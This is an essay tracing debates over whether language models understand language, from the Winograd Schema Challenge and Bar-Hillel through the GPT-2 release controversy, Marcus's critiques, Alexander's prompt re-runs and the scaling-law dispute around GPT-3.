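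Today's language models also interpret the "pen" holding John's toy box as a playpen. This is poor evidence by itself, because linguists have discussed the sentence in print since 1960 and the models have very probably seen the answer. A fair test requires sentences the models have not seen.

### The trophy and the suitcase

The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed such a test in 2010. He named it the Winograd Schema Challenge after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained the first example. The standard one is now this pair:

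- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it is too small.

"It" refers to the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Only one word differs between the sentences, so a rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one right and the other wrong. As with the pen, the reader has to know how sizes and containers work. A translator into French needs the same knowledge, because the French word for "trophy" is masculine and the word for "suitcase" is feminine, so "it" becomes *il* in the first sentence and *elle* in the second. *CRoW* (2023), a collection of common-sense tests, includes translation problems of this kind.

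For several years, programs did badly. In the only formal contest, held in 2016, the best of six programs scored 58 percent on a set of similar pronoun problems, according to *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023) counts a 2018 system's score of 57.1 percent on the original sentences as the first result better than chance.

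A language model can attempt the puzzle without any special training. Researchers replace "it" with "the trophy" and then with "the suitcase", and check which version the model gives a higher probability. GPT-2 scored 70.7 percent this way in February 2019. That May, Kocijan's group reached 72.5 percent with a model that had extra training on pronoun problems, and by November another such model had reached 90.1 percent. People score around 95 percent. GPT-3 scored about 88 percent in 2020 without the extra training. On WinoGrande, a set of about 44,000 newer puzzles filtered to remove easy clues, GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent in 2023, compared with 94 percent for people.

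Researchers still dispute whether this shows common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 2011 that the challenge would produce "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and no understanding. Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, who helped Levesque develop the test, now largely agree with him. In their paper with Kocijan and colleagues, they call it a mistake to assume that a machine would need common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. In 37 of the 273 standard sentences, word associations are enough to find the answer, as when a storm damages a roof and somebody has to get "it" repaired. Yanai Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that scores dropped significantly once they tightened the marking and corrected for such clues and for puzzles that had leaked into the training text.

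Kocijan and colleagues acknowledge a gap in that evidence. Elazar's group concentrated on models trained specially for the task, so its results are weak evidence about models like GPT-3 that did well without such training. The broader complaint in *The Defeat*, that language models often give nonsensical answers, is about the models of 2022 and earlier.

The dispute matters less for translation than it might seem, because the French reader gets the correct pronoun whichever side is right. Bar-Hillel argued that machines cannot reliably choose the right word because the choice takes knowledge of the world, which they cannot have. Machines now choose correctly most of the time, so at least one of his premises is wrong. The models may have acquired the knowledge from text, or the choice may need less knowledge than he supposed.

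### What Bar-Hillel got right

Bar-Hillel was right about the methods of his own day. One Georgetown group said it could translate Russian chemistry papers automatically and well. He replied that once the group published its program, anyone who took the trouble could, within a week, find a sentence it would get wrong. Given errors like "cages of different fabrics", he was very likely right. The same weakness persisted through decades of hand-written rules and phrase statistics, and into the first years of neural translation.

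He was wrong that the goal was unattainable "altogether", at least for widely written languages. Nobody ever compiled the universal encyclopedia, but networks learned enough from ordinary text to make most of the choices he thought would require one.

Bar-Hillel had already seen a possible way past the barrier he thought permanent. In 1952 he named a machine with a "learning" organ as one possible route to accurate automatic translation, though engineers had barely begun to build such organs. In the 1960 survey he wrote that he did not believe machines unable to learn "in a sophisticated sense of this word" would ever translate consistently well. That claim still stands, since the systems that succeeded all learn. But he left learning machines out of his main conclusion, and *The Future of Machine Translation* (Bar-Hillel, 1962) dismissed speculation about them as premature at best. Such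 speculation was premature in 1962, but his "never" could hold only if it remained so.

He was also a little too hopeful about the more modest alternative of having people correct machine output. In 1960 he expected centres doing this to compete on cost within three to five years. The Air Force had one fully running by February 1964, but it cost only slightly less than the Air Force's own translators and more than outside contractors.

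One of Bar-Hillel's warnings still applies. In 1960, some groups were prepared to accept smooth, complete translations that were right about 95 percent of the time. He thought this was dangerous because readers would have few clues to which sentences were wrong, and he preferred rough output that left the doubtful choices to an editor. Errors like "maritime piglets" were easy to spot, but modern systems' mistranslations are usually fluent, so a reader who doesn't know the original language may have no way to detect them.

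## The reaction to GPT-2, 2019 to 2022

When GPT-2 appeared, the main issue was again fluent text that readers could not trust. OpenAI, a research laboratory in San Francisco, announced the model on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, and OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. Its design, the transformer, relies on the attention mechanism that researchers first developed for translation. OpenAI had used the same design in an earlier model, GPT. GPT-2 was mostly a bigger version, with more than ten times the parameters and data.

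### Tasks without task-specific training

Programs that translated text or answered questions normally learned from thousands of examples of that one task. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019) tested whether a model could learn such tasks from web pages alone. Web pages contain many accidental examples, as when a writer quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English. A model that gets good enough at predicting text should learn to continue these passages correctly.

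The researchers therefore turned each task into a piece of text to continue. To get a summary, they put "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", at the end of a news article. To get a translation, they wrote pairs of English and French sentences joined by equals signs, then one more English sentence and an equals sign, and had the model write the French.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict text, and it set records on seven of eight standard tests of that skill without any training on the material those tests came from. It also did fairly well at reading comprehension, scoring 55, compared with 89 for people. That matched or beat three of four systems trained on more than 127,000 examples. But Radford and colleagues noticed that it often relied on simple tricks, such as answering a "who" question with a name from the document.

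Most of the other scores were poor. Translating from English to French, GPT-2 scored 5 on the BLEU scale, slightly worse than replacing each word with its nearest equivalent. A network Google built for translation had scored 34.8 in 2014. From French to English, GPT-2 scored 11.5. It was surprising that GPT-2 could translate at all, because the team had deliberately removed pages in other languages from its training data, and only about 10 megabytes of French remained.

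The GPT-2 paper described the model's performance without task-specific training as "far from use-able" in practice. GPT-2's summaries of articles scored 21.4 on a measure of overlap with human summaries, compared with 21.0 for three sentences picked at random from the article. The summaries often confused details, such as how many cars were in a crash. GPT-2 also answered only 4.1 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look things up answered 30 to 50 percent. Alec Radford of OpenAI, who had thought of himself as good at trivia, tried 100 of the questions under the same conditions and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous count.

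Radford's team had also trained three smaller models of the same design. On a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the four sizes got 46, 55, 60 and 63 percent right, while people get more than 95. Each increase in size raised the score by less than the one before, but the increases also shrank, from threefold to twofold. On the factual questions, the smallest model got no more than 1 percent right. From these results, a reader in 2019 could reasonably have expected either fast or slow progress. OpenAI expected scores to keep rising with more data and computing power. There was some support for this, since even the largest model was still improving when training stopped.

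GPT-2's writing amazed people. Given the first lines of a story or a news report, it could sometimes continue for a page in the right style. OpenAI reported that the model produced reasonable samples about half the time on familiar topics such as Brexit, and did worse on technical ones. OpenAI had chosen the published samples by hand, and it mentioned failures such as the model writing about fires burning under water.

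The most famous sample was a news report about the discovery of talking unicorns. Sarah Constantin pointed out its contradictions in *Humans Who Are Not Concentrating Are Not General Intelligences*. The animals have a single distinctive horn in one sentence and four horns in the next, and they may descend from a human and a unicorn. A reader who skims can easily miss these problems.

### The staged release

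In February 2019, OpenAI released only the smallest version of GPT-2, which had 124 million parameters. It warned that people could use the largest version to write misleading news, impersonate others online, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI called the release an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right.

Many researchers were furious about the secrecy. Axios, in *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, reported "massive blowback", including accusations of a media stunt, and said it knew of no earlier case in which a major research group had kept AI work secret for safety. VentureBeat's *AI Weekly* reported that François Chollet, creator of the neural network software Keras, called it an irresponsible publicity stunt. Anima Anandkumar, a research director at the chip maker Nvidia, objected that secrecy would hurt students and poorly funded academics but hardly slow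 down anyone with bad intentions. Helen Toner, however, wrote for CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that the response in policy circles was mostly favourable.

The charge of publicity-seeking had some basis. The Next Web's *Who's afraid of OpenAI's big bad text generator* reproduced a message in which the language researcher Matt Gardner complained that journalists had seen the results early, while no researcher he knew of had seen the large model. The digital rights group EFF quoted one of the resulting headlines, "Brace for the robot apocalypse." But OpenAI had said that it wanted to start a public discussion about what researchers should publish, and giving the press early access would serve that purpose too.

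OpenAI released a model with 355 million parameters in May and one with 774 million in August. By then other people had copied the work. Vanya Cohen, who had just finished a master's degree, had built an open version of GPT-2. He told MIT Technology Review that withholding the original slowed research on countermeasures more than it slowed copying (*OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI*, 2019). Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was milder in his criticism, applauding the intention but questioning "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

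OpenAI released the full model in November. In *GPT-2 1.5B release*, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", though a centre that studies terrorism had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. Survey respondents rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 6.72 for the model half its size, so withholding the full model after releasing the smaller one had achieved little. OpenAI had warned only that misuse was possible, which is too vague to be judged right or wrong. The evidence, at least for 2019, favours the people who thought the alarm was exaggerated.

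Some critics also thought GPT-2 was unimportant. Jeremy Howard, who had helped develop the training methods behind such models, described the academic reaction the day after the announcement in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019). He wrote that most of his colleagues in language research thought the model was "nothing special" and did not belong in the news. Howard agreed that it contained no real algorithmic leap, but he thought that showing something is possible is often the hardest step in technology, and he said every layperson he had spoken to was stunned. His colleagues were judging the novelty of the design, and the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012 would also have done badly by that standard.

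### What Marcus granted and what he found

In January 2020, The Gradient published the most detailed case against GPT-2, *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*, by Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had founded two AI companies. Marcus treated the model as an experiment on the old philosophical question of how much of the mind is innate. Nativists, including Marcus, believe the mind starts out with a lot of structure, such as a grammar or basic ideas of objects, space and time, while empiricists, in the tradition of John Locke, believe nearly everything comes from experience. Marcus thought GPT-2 came very close to Locke's blank slate, because nobody had programmed it with the concept of a noun or an object.

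Marcus also used GPT-2 to test a more recent idea, Geoffrey Hinton's 2015 suggestion that lists of numbers, which Hinton called "thought vectors", could represent thoughts well enough to give machines common sense. GPT-2 represents everything as lists of numbers. Marcus wrote that if it could converse and reason, that would vindicate Hinton and be a powerful indictment of linguistics.

Marcus credited GPT-2 with six strengths. Its sentences were nearly always grammatical and usually idiomatic, which he called a major advance. It was fairly good at staying on topic, and impressively good at sticking to the people and things in a passage. It could sometimes answer everyday factual questions. Engineers had not needed to write rules about boats or eclipses, because the behaviour came from one algorithm and a huge amount of text. It also coped very well with typing errors and missing words. When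 he typed that he had grown up in Athens and left the next sentence unfinished after the word "fluent", it continued with "Greek", and it did equally well with Rome, Rio de Janeiro and Shanghai.

He found the failures by typing the beginnings of sentences that take a little thought to finish. GPT-2 gave five as the total when one trophy was added to two on a table, and 24 as the number of cookies on four plates that held one each. When a prompt described someone leaving their keys in a pub and going home, it placed the keys "on that old genie in a little tower in England somewhere". It completed a sentence about a person who grew up in Hamburg with fluent English as their language, and one about a person from Mykonos with Creole. Given that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C, it repeated that A is bigger than B.

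When Marcus first posted such examples, Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, dismissed them as a quirk limited to numbers, so the essay includes many that involve no arithmetic. The answers also varied widely between attempts. GPT-2 answered the same question about the language of a man from Delphi with Greek, then Latin, then Coptic Arabic.

Marcus also reported an overall score for the model of about 20.6 percent on a pilot benchmark he had introduced at a conference in December 2019. He didn't report a human score or the number of questions, so the figure adds little to the examples.

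Marcus explained why so many people were impressed by comparing GPT-2 to ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist by matching keywords. If a user mentioned a wife, ELIZA asked about relationships, and people readily believed that it understood them. He wrote that GPT-2 understood relationships no better than ELIZA and merely had "a larger database". Readers did supply much of the meaning themselves in both cases, but the programs were less alike. A person wrote ELIZA's rules by hand, whereas Marcus had just listed the absence of such rules as one of GPT-2's strengths.

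He concluded that GPT-2 was a monumental experiment in Locke's hypothesis and that "so far it has failed". He called the model both a triumph for empiricism and a clear sign that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

### Which sentences were forecasts

Most of Marcus's essay accurately describes GPT-2 as it was at the time. He wrote that the model could not follow a simple sequence of events and that its knowledge was "superficial and unreliable". Radford's team had published scores consistent with this. Marcus also used the words "so far" and "thus far", leaving open the possibility that a later model would do better. People who quote the essay as a failed prediction tend to omit those words.

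The advice about investment goes further, because it implies a prediction about the method. It makes sense only if more data and computing power would have brought poor returns compared with something else. Marcus's reasons were that problems networks had in the mid-1990s remained nearly 25 years later, and that empiricism had by then had "every advantage in the world".

The second reason was wrong. Marcus wrote that companies had invested billions of dollars in systems like GPT-2, but Howard had estimated that another group could repeat GPT-2's training for about $100,000, including a generous allowance for mistakes. A large company could have afforded a far bigger attempt. Marcus also pointed out that an influential network from the 1990s had learned from 8 million times less text. That shows how much the scale had already grown, but not how much further it could grow. GPT-3, which OpenAI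 released later in 2020, had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2.

Marcus's advice cannot be scored as a forecast, because he specified no task, date or probability, and because money spent on other approaches might have been worthwhile even if scaling also worked.

In the essay, Marcus also disputed a claim by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who had told The New Yorker that a machine able to predict the next word perfectly would have the equivalent of understanding. Marcus called this fundamentally misguided, because people often understand words they did not expect perfectly well, as Shakespeare's audience did when he compared someone to a summer's day. He argued that comprehension is about working out what has happened, and that prediction is only one component of it.

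The example of the surprised theatregoers shows that people can understand without predicting perfectly. It doesn't contradict Sutskever, who had claimed the converse, that nothing could predict perfectly without understanding. Marcus's trophy example slightly supports Sutskever. The best prediction of the missing number is "three", and a model that can count will make it more often than one that can't, so training on prediction rewards counting, though perhaps very weakly. In January 2020, neither of them had the evidence to determine whether any feasible amount of training would be enough.

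### Dreams and grammar

Other people saw the same mistakes and were impressed. A week after the announcement, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Do Neural Nets Dream Of Electric Hobbits?* that a program cannot model language without also modelling the world to some degree. One of his examples was a battle scene that GPT-2 wrote when given a sentence about Legolas and Gimli, two characters from *The Lord of the Rings*. Without being told to, GPT-2 added Aragorn, Gandalf and a magic ring, let the heroes win and had them make speeches afterwards.

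"But the details are a mess," Alexander added. Gimli is in the thick of the fighting but has taken no part in it, and the number of rings keeps changing. Alexander thought this resembled a dream, and suggested that the resemblance was more than a coincidence. According to one theory, the brain constantly predicts what its senses will report next. The senses correct these predictions while a person is awake, but during sleep the predictions continue uncorrected. GPT-2 also continues from a prompt with nothing to check it against the world.

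Alexander admitted that he did not fully follow the neuroscience, and he also offered a simpler explanation. Perhaps GPT-2 was inconsistent just because it was a weak predictor, since keeping characters and settings consistent is the hardest part of predicting text. If so, a stronger predictor should make fewer such mistakes. Marcus instead took the inconsistency as a sign that the approach lacked something essential. Samples from a single model could not show which explanation was right.

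In 2019, the blogger nostalgebraist published a different complaint, that the people who study language were not interested enough in GPT-2. He agreed that it had no common sense, and he did not much care whether it was on the path to human-like AI. But when he was reading those researchers' books in the early 2000s, nobody could write a program that produced good English. GPT-2 did, with irregular verbs, long nested clauses and a sense of style. After extra training on Vladimir Nabokov's novels, it wrote passages that he thought would have been good coming from Nabokov.

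His main evidence against Marcus came from Marcus's own 2001 book, *The Algebraic Mind*, which examined 21 neural networks that researchers had built to form the English past tense. Marcus found that the successful networks had in effect implemented a rule, such as "take any verb and add -ed", sometimes without their makers noticing. He concluded that people should stop asking whether networks or rules were correct and find out which features a successful network needs. By 2019, however, he was objecting that deep learning has no direct way to handle compositionality, which is how a sentence's meaning depends on the meanings of its parts.

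To nostalgebraist, this looked like forgetting the book's lesson. He argued that linguists would learn something important from GPT-2 whether or not it had compositionality. If nobody can write well without compositionality, then GPT-2 must have it in some form, however hard it is to see. If GPT-2 lacks it, then a writer can do without it to a greater degree than any linguist had suspected.

The argument is good, though accepting the second possibility means accepting most of Marcus's position, since he had never denied that the sentences were fluent. It works better against the psychologist Steven Pinker, who had said that GPT-2 was "amnesic" about how it had begun a sentence and so couldn't make its words agree consistently. Pinker was wrong about how GPT-2 worked. It could process up to 1,024 words and pieces of words at a time, far more than almost any sentence contains.

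About a year later, nostalgebraist reviewed his essay and withdrew parts of it. He still believed that GPT-2 was valuable evidence about language and that important scholars were ignoring it. But two OpenAI papers from 2020 had made him doubt his suggestion that the transformer was specially suited to language. The first made it more plausible that an older type of network would do about as well with much more data and computing power, and the second showed the transformer working on images, video and mathematics too.

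He also admitted that he had exaggerated how far the field had followed Marcus's 2001 advice, partly because he enjoyed the irony. Marcus had wanted researchers to build in human knowledge on purpose, and the transformer's designers had not done so. This correction makes GPT-2 a better test of Locke's hypothesis than the original essay had implied. If the design contains little that is specific to language, the model must have learned its grammar almost entirely from text.

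### Nine prompts in 2022

By 2022, OpenAI had given Alexander access to its latest language model, which he described only as an advanced version of GPT-3. For *My Bet* (Alexander, 2022), he tested it on nine of Marcus's prompts that GPT-2 had completed badly, using Marcus's exact wording.

| Beginning, shortened | GPT-2 | Later GPT-3 model | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another: the total is | five | three | right |
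| Four plates with one cookie each: the total is | 24 | 4 | right |
| Keys left in a pub, owner goes home: they are now | in a tower in England | in my purse | wrong |
| A bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving | 6–8 drops of beer | a third of a litre of water | wrong |
| Drink a bottle of hydrochloric acid and you will | get sick of it fast | die | right |
| Drop an anvil on your foot and it will tend to | cramp up | bleed | doubtful |
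| Grew up in Mykonos, speaks fluent | Creole | Greek | right |
| Grew up in Trenton, speaks fluent | Spanish | Spanish | doubtful |
| Grew up in Hamburg, speaks fluent | English | German | right |

The later model therefore got between five and seven right, depending on how one scores its answers about the anvil and Trenton. Alexander tended to defend even the model's mistakes. He argued that nobody from New Jersey tells other Americans that they speak fluent English, so a person who mentions being fluent in something probably means another language. When he rewrote the sentence to ask for the person's most likely first language, the model answered English. He defended the answer about the keys similarly, arguing that someone who says where their keys are "now" usually means that the keys have moved. After his first rewording, the model answered that the keys would be gone by morning. It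 answered correctly after his second, which was a plain question.

With only nine prompts, five correct answers would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere between about 21 and 86 percent, even if the prompts were a random sample of such questions. They were far from random, because GPT-2 had got every one of them wrong. Marcus had reported that GPT-2's answers changed from one attempt to the next, so GPT-2 itself might well have passed one or two on a second try. A fairer comparison would have given both models the same new questions several times each. It would also have shown whether the later model failed at anything GPT-2 could do, which can't be learned from a list of GPT-2's failures.

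The marking was lenient as well. One answer counted as right even though the speaker, who grew up in Hamburg, claims fluent German "but I am not a native speaker". Rewording a question is a reasonable way to find out what a model can do, but the questions were not reworded for GPT-2. The later model may also have been trained on Marcus's widely read essay. Alexander tried a similar example alongside each prompt to rule out answers that OpenAI had put in by hand, and was satisfied, but he did not publish those results.

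Alexander credited the improvement to size, but it is uncertain how much size explains. He called the model bigger but gave no number of parameters. By 2022 OpenAI was also giving its GPT-3 models further training to follow instructions, using example answers and ratings from people. This training could easily affect whether a model treats "the total number is" as a sum to work out or as the start of a rambling story. A test of size alone would have needed models that differed only in size, like the four that Radford's team had compared in 2019.

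The re-run is still evidence against the forecast implied by Marcus's advice. The later model could count trophies without anyone giving it a grammar or a built-in theory of objects. It came from the line of research that Marcus had suggested looking beyond, and it finished most of his sentences sensibly little more than two years after he published them.

Marcus's deeper claim was that people have some kind of intelligence that models like GPT-2 lack and that no successor will acquire. Alexander suspected this was wrong, but he wrote that Marcus might be right and did not think the re-run could settle it. To show why, he imagined someone complaining that ELIZA says hello again if the user says hello in the middle of a conversation. A programmer could soon build an ELIZA that keeps track of the conversation, and it would still be nothing like a person. A newer model's success at a task refutes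 the deeper claim only if the task needs the missing kind of intelligence, and Marcus had not said in advance which tasks do.

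## GPT-3 and the dispute over scaling

In January 2020, the month Marcus advised investing in other approaches, a group at OpenAI published measurements directly relevant to his advice. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained language models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters and measured how well each one predicted text it had not seen. The models' predictions improved with size according to a simple formula. OpenAI then built GPT-3, which was far bigger than any model in the study, and sceptics and enthusiasts spent the next two years arguing about what even bigger models would be able to do.

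### The formula

Researchers call a model's prediction error its loss. Raschka (2026) explains it in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given "I really like", the model assigns "chocolate" a probability p. Its loss on that word is −ln p, which is 0 when p is 1 and grows as p shrinks. If p is 25 percent, the loss is about 1.39. A model's overall loss is the average over all the words, or pieces of words, in a long test text.

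For models with plenty of data and training time, Kaplan and colleagues found that

L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and N_c is a constant. Doubling N multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. Increasing N tenfold multiplies it by 10^−0.076, or about 0.84, a cut of 16 percent. A model with a loss of 3.0 typically gives the right word a probability of about 5 percent. With ten times the parameters, its loss would be 2.52 and that probability would be about 8 percent. Another tenfold increase would raise the probability to about 12 percent. Each tenfold increase costs far more than the one before and reduces the loss by less.

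Kaplan and colleagues found similar curves for data and computing power, and that the arrangement of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of GPT-2's design, which has 48 narrower ones. They wrote that the trend must flatten before the loss reaches zero, but they saw no sign of this at the largest sizes they tested. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls such a law a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope can change with the conditions.

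GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as GPT-2. The formula implies that an increase of that size lowers the loss by about 30 percent. The GPT-3 models' losses stayed close to the predicted trend.

The 2020 paper implied that a lab with ten times the computing power should make its model about five times bigger but use only about twice as much text. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found instead that size and text should grow at about the same rate. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, beat one four times its size by learning from more text. GPT-3 was therefore probably too big for the amount of text it learned from, so its failures are poor evidence of the method's limits.

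### Why loss does not predict abilities

Loss is an average over every word, and most words have nothing to do with any particular ability. Suppose that one word in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and that a bigger model raises the probability of the right answer from 1 percent to 90 percent. The loss on those words falls by 4.5, but the overall loss falls by only 0.00045, which is too small to see on a graph even though the model has learned to add.

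Tasks with several steps cause another problem. If a task takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, it completes the task about once in a thousand attempts. At 80 percent per step it succeeds 11 percent of the time, and at 95 percent it succeeds 60 percent of the time. Steady improvement on each step therefore looks like a sudden leap when only the completed task is measured. Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) describes a common pattern in which performance stays trivial over a long range of training budgets and then rises sharply.

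Some of these leaps may be more predictable than they look. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani et al., 2025) found that a simple power law describes how accuracy on several popular benchmarks grows with the training budget. A developer who has a benchmark and some smaller models to test on it can use this to predict a larger model's accuracy, but not to predict an ability that nobody has thought of testing. GPT-3 had several such abilities. Given a few examples in the prompt, it could unscramble words, use an invented word in a sentence and do three-digit arithmetic.

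### Gwern's case for bigger models

GPT-3's release in May 2020 attracted little interest from researchers at first. The pseudonymous writer Gwern thought they had missed the most important result in the field. His essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* argued that simple networks become steadily more intelligent as they grow, provided they learn from enough varied data. He had not expected GPT-3 to do so well, because results from other large models had led him to think returns would start to shrink by about 100 billion parameters.

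Gwern's explanation starts from the idea that neural networks are lazy. A small network with limited data does best by memorising, and it can store tens of thousands of additions as separate facts, but not every sum on the internet. With enough data, the simplest way to predict all those sums is to learn how to add, and Gwern thought other kinds of reasoning develop in the same way. He offered this as a suggestion about a heavily debated question, and GPT-3 alone could not confirm it.

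The economic part of the argument was stronger. By his estimate, GPT-3 had cost about $5 million to train, a lot for a university but very little for a government or a large company. Somebody could therefore afford a model a hundred or a thousand times bigger, and would probably build one if the scaling trends continued.

Gwern acknowledged that he could not predict which abilities would come next. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written in May 2022, he correctly reported that the scaling curves had not bent, but he wrongly expected the big companies to be too afraid of bad publicity to let the public use their models directly. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and its competitors rushed to follow. Gwern later added a note calling his expectation about the companies his most important wrong prediction.

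### An octopus, a table and a wall

Bender and Koller illustrated their 2020 argument about form and meaning with an octopus. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually cuts in and pretends to be one of the speakers. It does well at small talk. Then the other speaker reports that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it has no useful advice.

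The bear example makes the argument partly a prediction about performance, and that prediction depends on how little the octopus has read. The octopus has seen only two people's messages, while GPT-3 learned from a large share of the public internet, where people have written a great deal about bears, sticks and what happens when someone uses a stick against a bear. Bender and Koller could reply that a model giving good advice still doesn't know what a bear is. That may be right, but then a model's advice about the bear can no longer be used to test whether it understands.

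In August 2020, Marcus and Davis made a more practical case in *GPT-3, Bloviator*. OpenAI had not given them access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, ran their prompts. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that the model learns correlations between words "and nothing more", and that a hundred times more data had helped "only a bit". They had confused data with parameters. The number of parameters had grown more than a hundredfold, but by their own figure GPT-3 had learned from 450 gigabytes of text, about eleven times as much as GPT-2.

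Marcus and Davis knew that GPT-3 could get the juice question right, because it chose "safe" when they set it as a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures. They objected that a user can't know in advance which wording will work. This is a good reason not to rely on GPT-3, but weaker evidence that the model lacked the knowledge.

The blogger nostalgebraist, who had defended GPT-2 against Marcus, explained why in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). A language model learns to continue text by all kinds of people, including ignorant and confused ones, so it is partly trained to make the mistakes those writers would have made. Prompting can therefore greatly underestimate a model's knowledge. It can also exaggerate the benefit of size, because a bigger model is better at guessing what the questioner wants, and a tester may mistake this for greater skill at the task.

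He nevertheless expected bigger models to disappoint. He agreed with the enthusiasts that loss would keep falling and that a model with a low enough loss would need most human abilities, but he doubted that any affordable increase in size would bring models noticeably closer to that point. BERT-Large, which was 500 times smaller than GPT-3, did about as well on most tasks in the GPT-3 paper after being trained on each task. He thought this suggested that size mainly made existing abilities more dependable. He predicted that future models would be useful but "banal", and would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. He also predicted that they would remain relatively weak at abstract reasoning, and that "little will come of it".

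He also made a smaller forecast, that GPT-4 would still make one kind of mistake GPT-3 had made, but less often. In GPT-3's summary of a Harry Potter film, the headmaster, Dumbledore, dies and later turns up alive in the hospital.

Nostalgebraist wrote most of the essay in July 2021 and published it unfinished that November, when he no longer endorsed all of it. He added that in early results from a large collection of tests, models improved abruptly on some tasks at around 100 billion parameters, which he had thought almost never happened. The forecast about abstract reasoning has since failed, because later models have done important original mathematics. But the forecast was about the effect of making models larger, and much of the improvement in reasoning came from new kinds of training.

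Yann LeCun made a bolder claim in January 2022. He told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that pushing a table also moves the phone on it, because this is too obvious for anyone to write down. Within about a year, text-only models correctly answered what would happen to the phone. Some may have read about LeCun's example, but his reasoning was doubtful anyway. A model could learn the rule without seeing it stated if people have written often enough about similar cases, such as cups on trays and luggage on trains.

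LeCun's claim is unusually easy to judge because he named a task and ruled out every model of a certain kind. *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which Marcus published in Nautilus that March, is much harder to judge because he didn't specify what would count as a wall or when deep learning would hit it. He argued that scaling laws are only observed regularities, that they measure word prediction, not comprehension, and that models larger than GPT-3 were already faltering on truthfulness and common sense. GPT-4, released a year later, was much better than GPT-3 on almost every test. Marcus later said on Twitter that he had warned everyone in 2022 that scaling would run out. *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do*, a forum post from February 2025, replied that scaling would run out some day but clearly had not yet.

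### Six more prompts

In June 2022, Alexander re-ran Marcus's GPT-2 prompts for *My Bet* and also tried six prompts that GPT-3 had failed in the article by Marcus and Davis.

| Situation in the prompt | GPT-3 in 2020 | Later model in 2022 | Alexander's mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little grape juice in the cranberry juice | the drinker dies | the drinker takes a sip to check the taste | right |
| A table too wide for the doorway | cut the door in half | take the legs off the table | right |
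| A lawyer with a stained suit and a clean bathing suit | wears the bathing suit to court | wears it, but admits it is not normal court attire | half |
| Jack already has a top, so Penny advises against another | "He will get a top" | "He will like a bottom" | wrong |
| Clothes still at the dry cleaner's: where are they? | "I have a lot of clothes" | at the dry cleaner's | right |
| Lemonade stirred with a cigarette | someone founds a cremation association | the ash makes the lemonade more bitter | right |

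The total was 4.5 out of 6. Like the nine earlier prompts, these were all known failures of the older model. Alexander later asked a five-year-old the questions from both sets, and the child scored 73 percent, compared with 63 percent for the newer model. One child proves little, but the result counts against the view that such mistakes show that a mind has no model of the world.

Marcus replied in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*. He accepted that the chance of a correct answer on any given example had risen, at least from GPT-2 to GPT-3. But he saw no reason to think that this had fixed the underlying problem, the lack of "cognitive models of the world". Bigger models had seen more examples of how people use words, he said, but he and Davis could still easily make them fail. He offered to bet that within a day of unrestricted access to GPT-4, they would find many failures of physical,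 temporal and causal reasoning.

Alexander turned down the bet on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, because he expected Marcus to win it. The bet would have settled very little, because two determined experts could find many failures whether a model was wrong 1% of the time or half the time. To test for an underlying fault, Marcus would have had to say how often a model with the fault must fail, or on which tasks.

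Alexander also compared the models' sizes with the brain's on Astral Codex Ten. He guessed that the brain has the equivalent of 100 trillion parameters, about a thousand times as many as GPT-3, though he called the guess irresponsible. He argued that a much smaller model's failures could not show that a brain-sized one would fail too. He was close to 50–50 on whether pattern-matching alone could grow into reasoning, and gave a 66 percent chance that before 2030 some language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes in practical reasoning. Marcus replied again, arguing in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* that it probably does.

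### Pinker, Aaronson and Hofstadter

Steven Pinker joined the dispute the same month on the blog of Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was about to spend a year at OpenAI. Pinker distinguished the scientific question of whether people think as GPT-3 does from the engineering question of whether bigger models will lead to humanlike AI. He had a strong argument on the scientific question. GPT-3 had learned from half a trillion words, equivalent to about 10,000 years of continuous speech, while children become fairly good at language in three years. Later successes by language models weaken this argument only if the models also learn from far less text.

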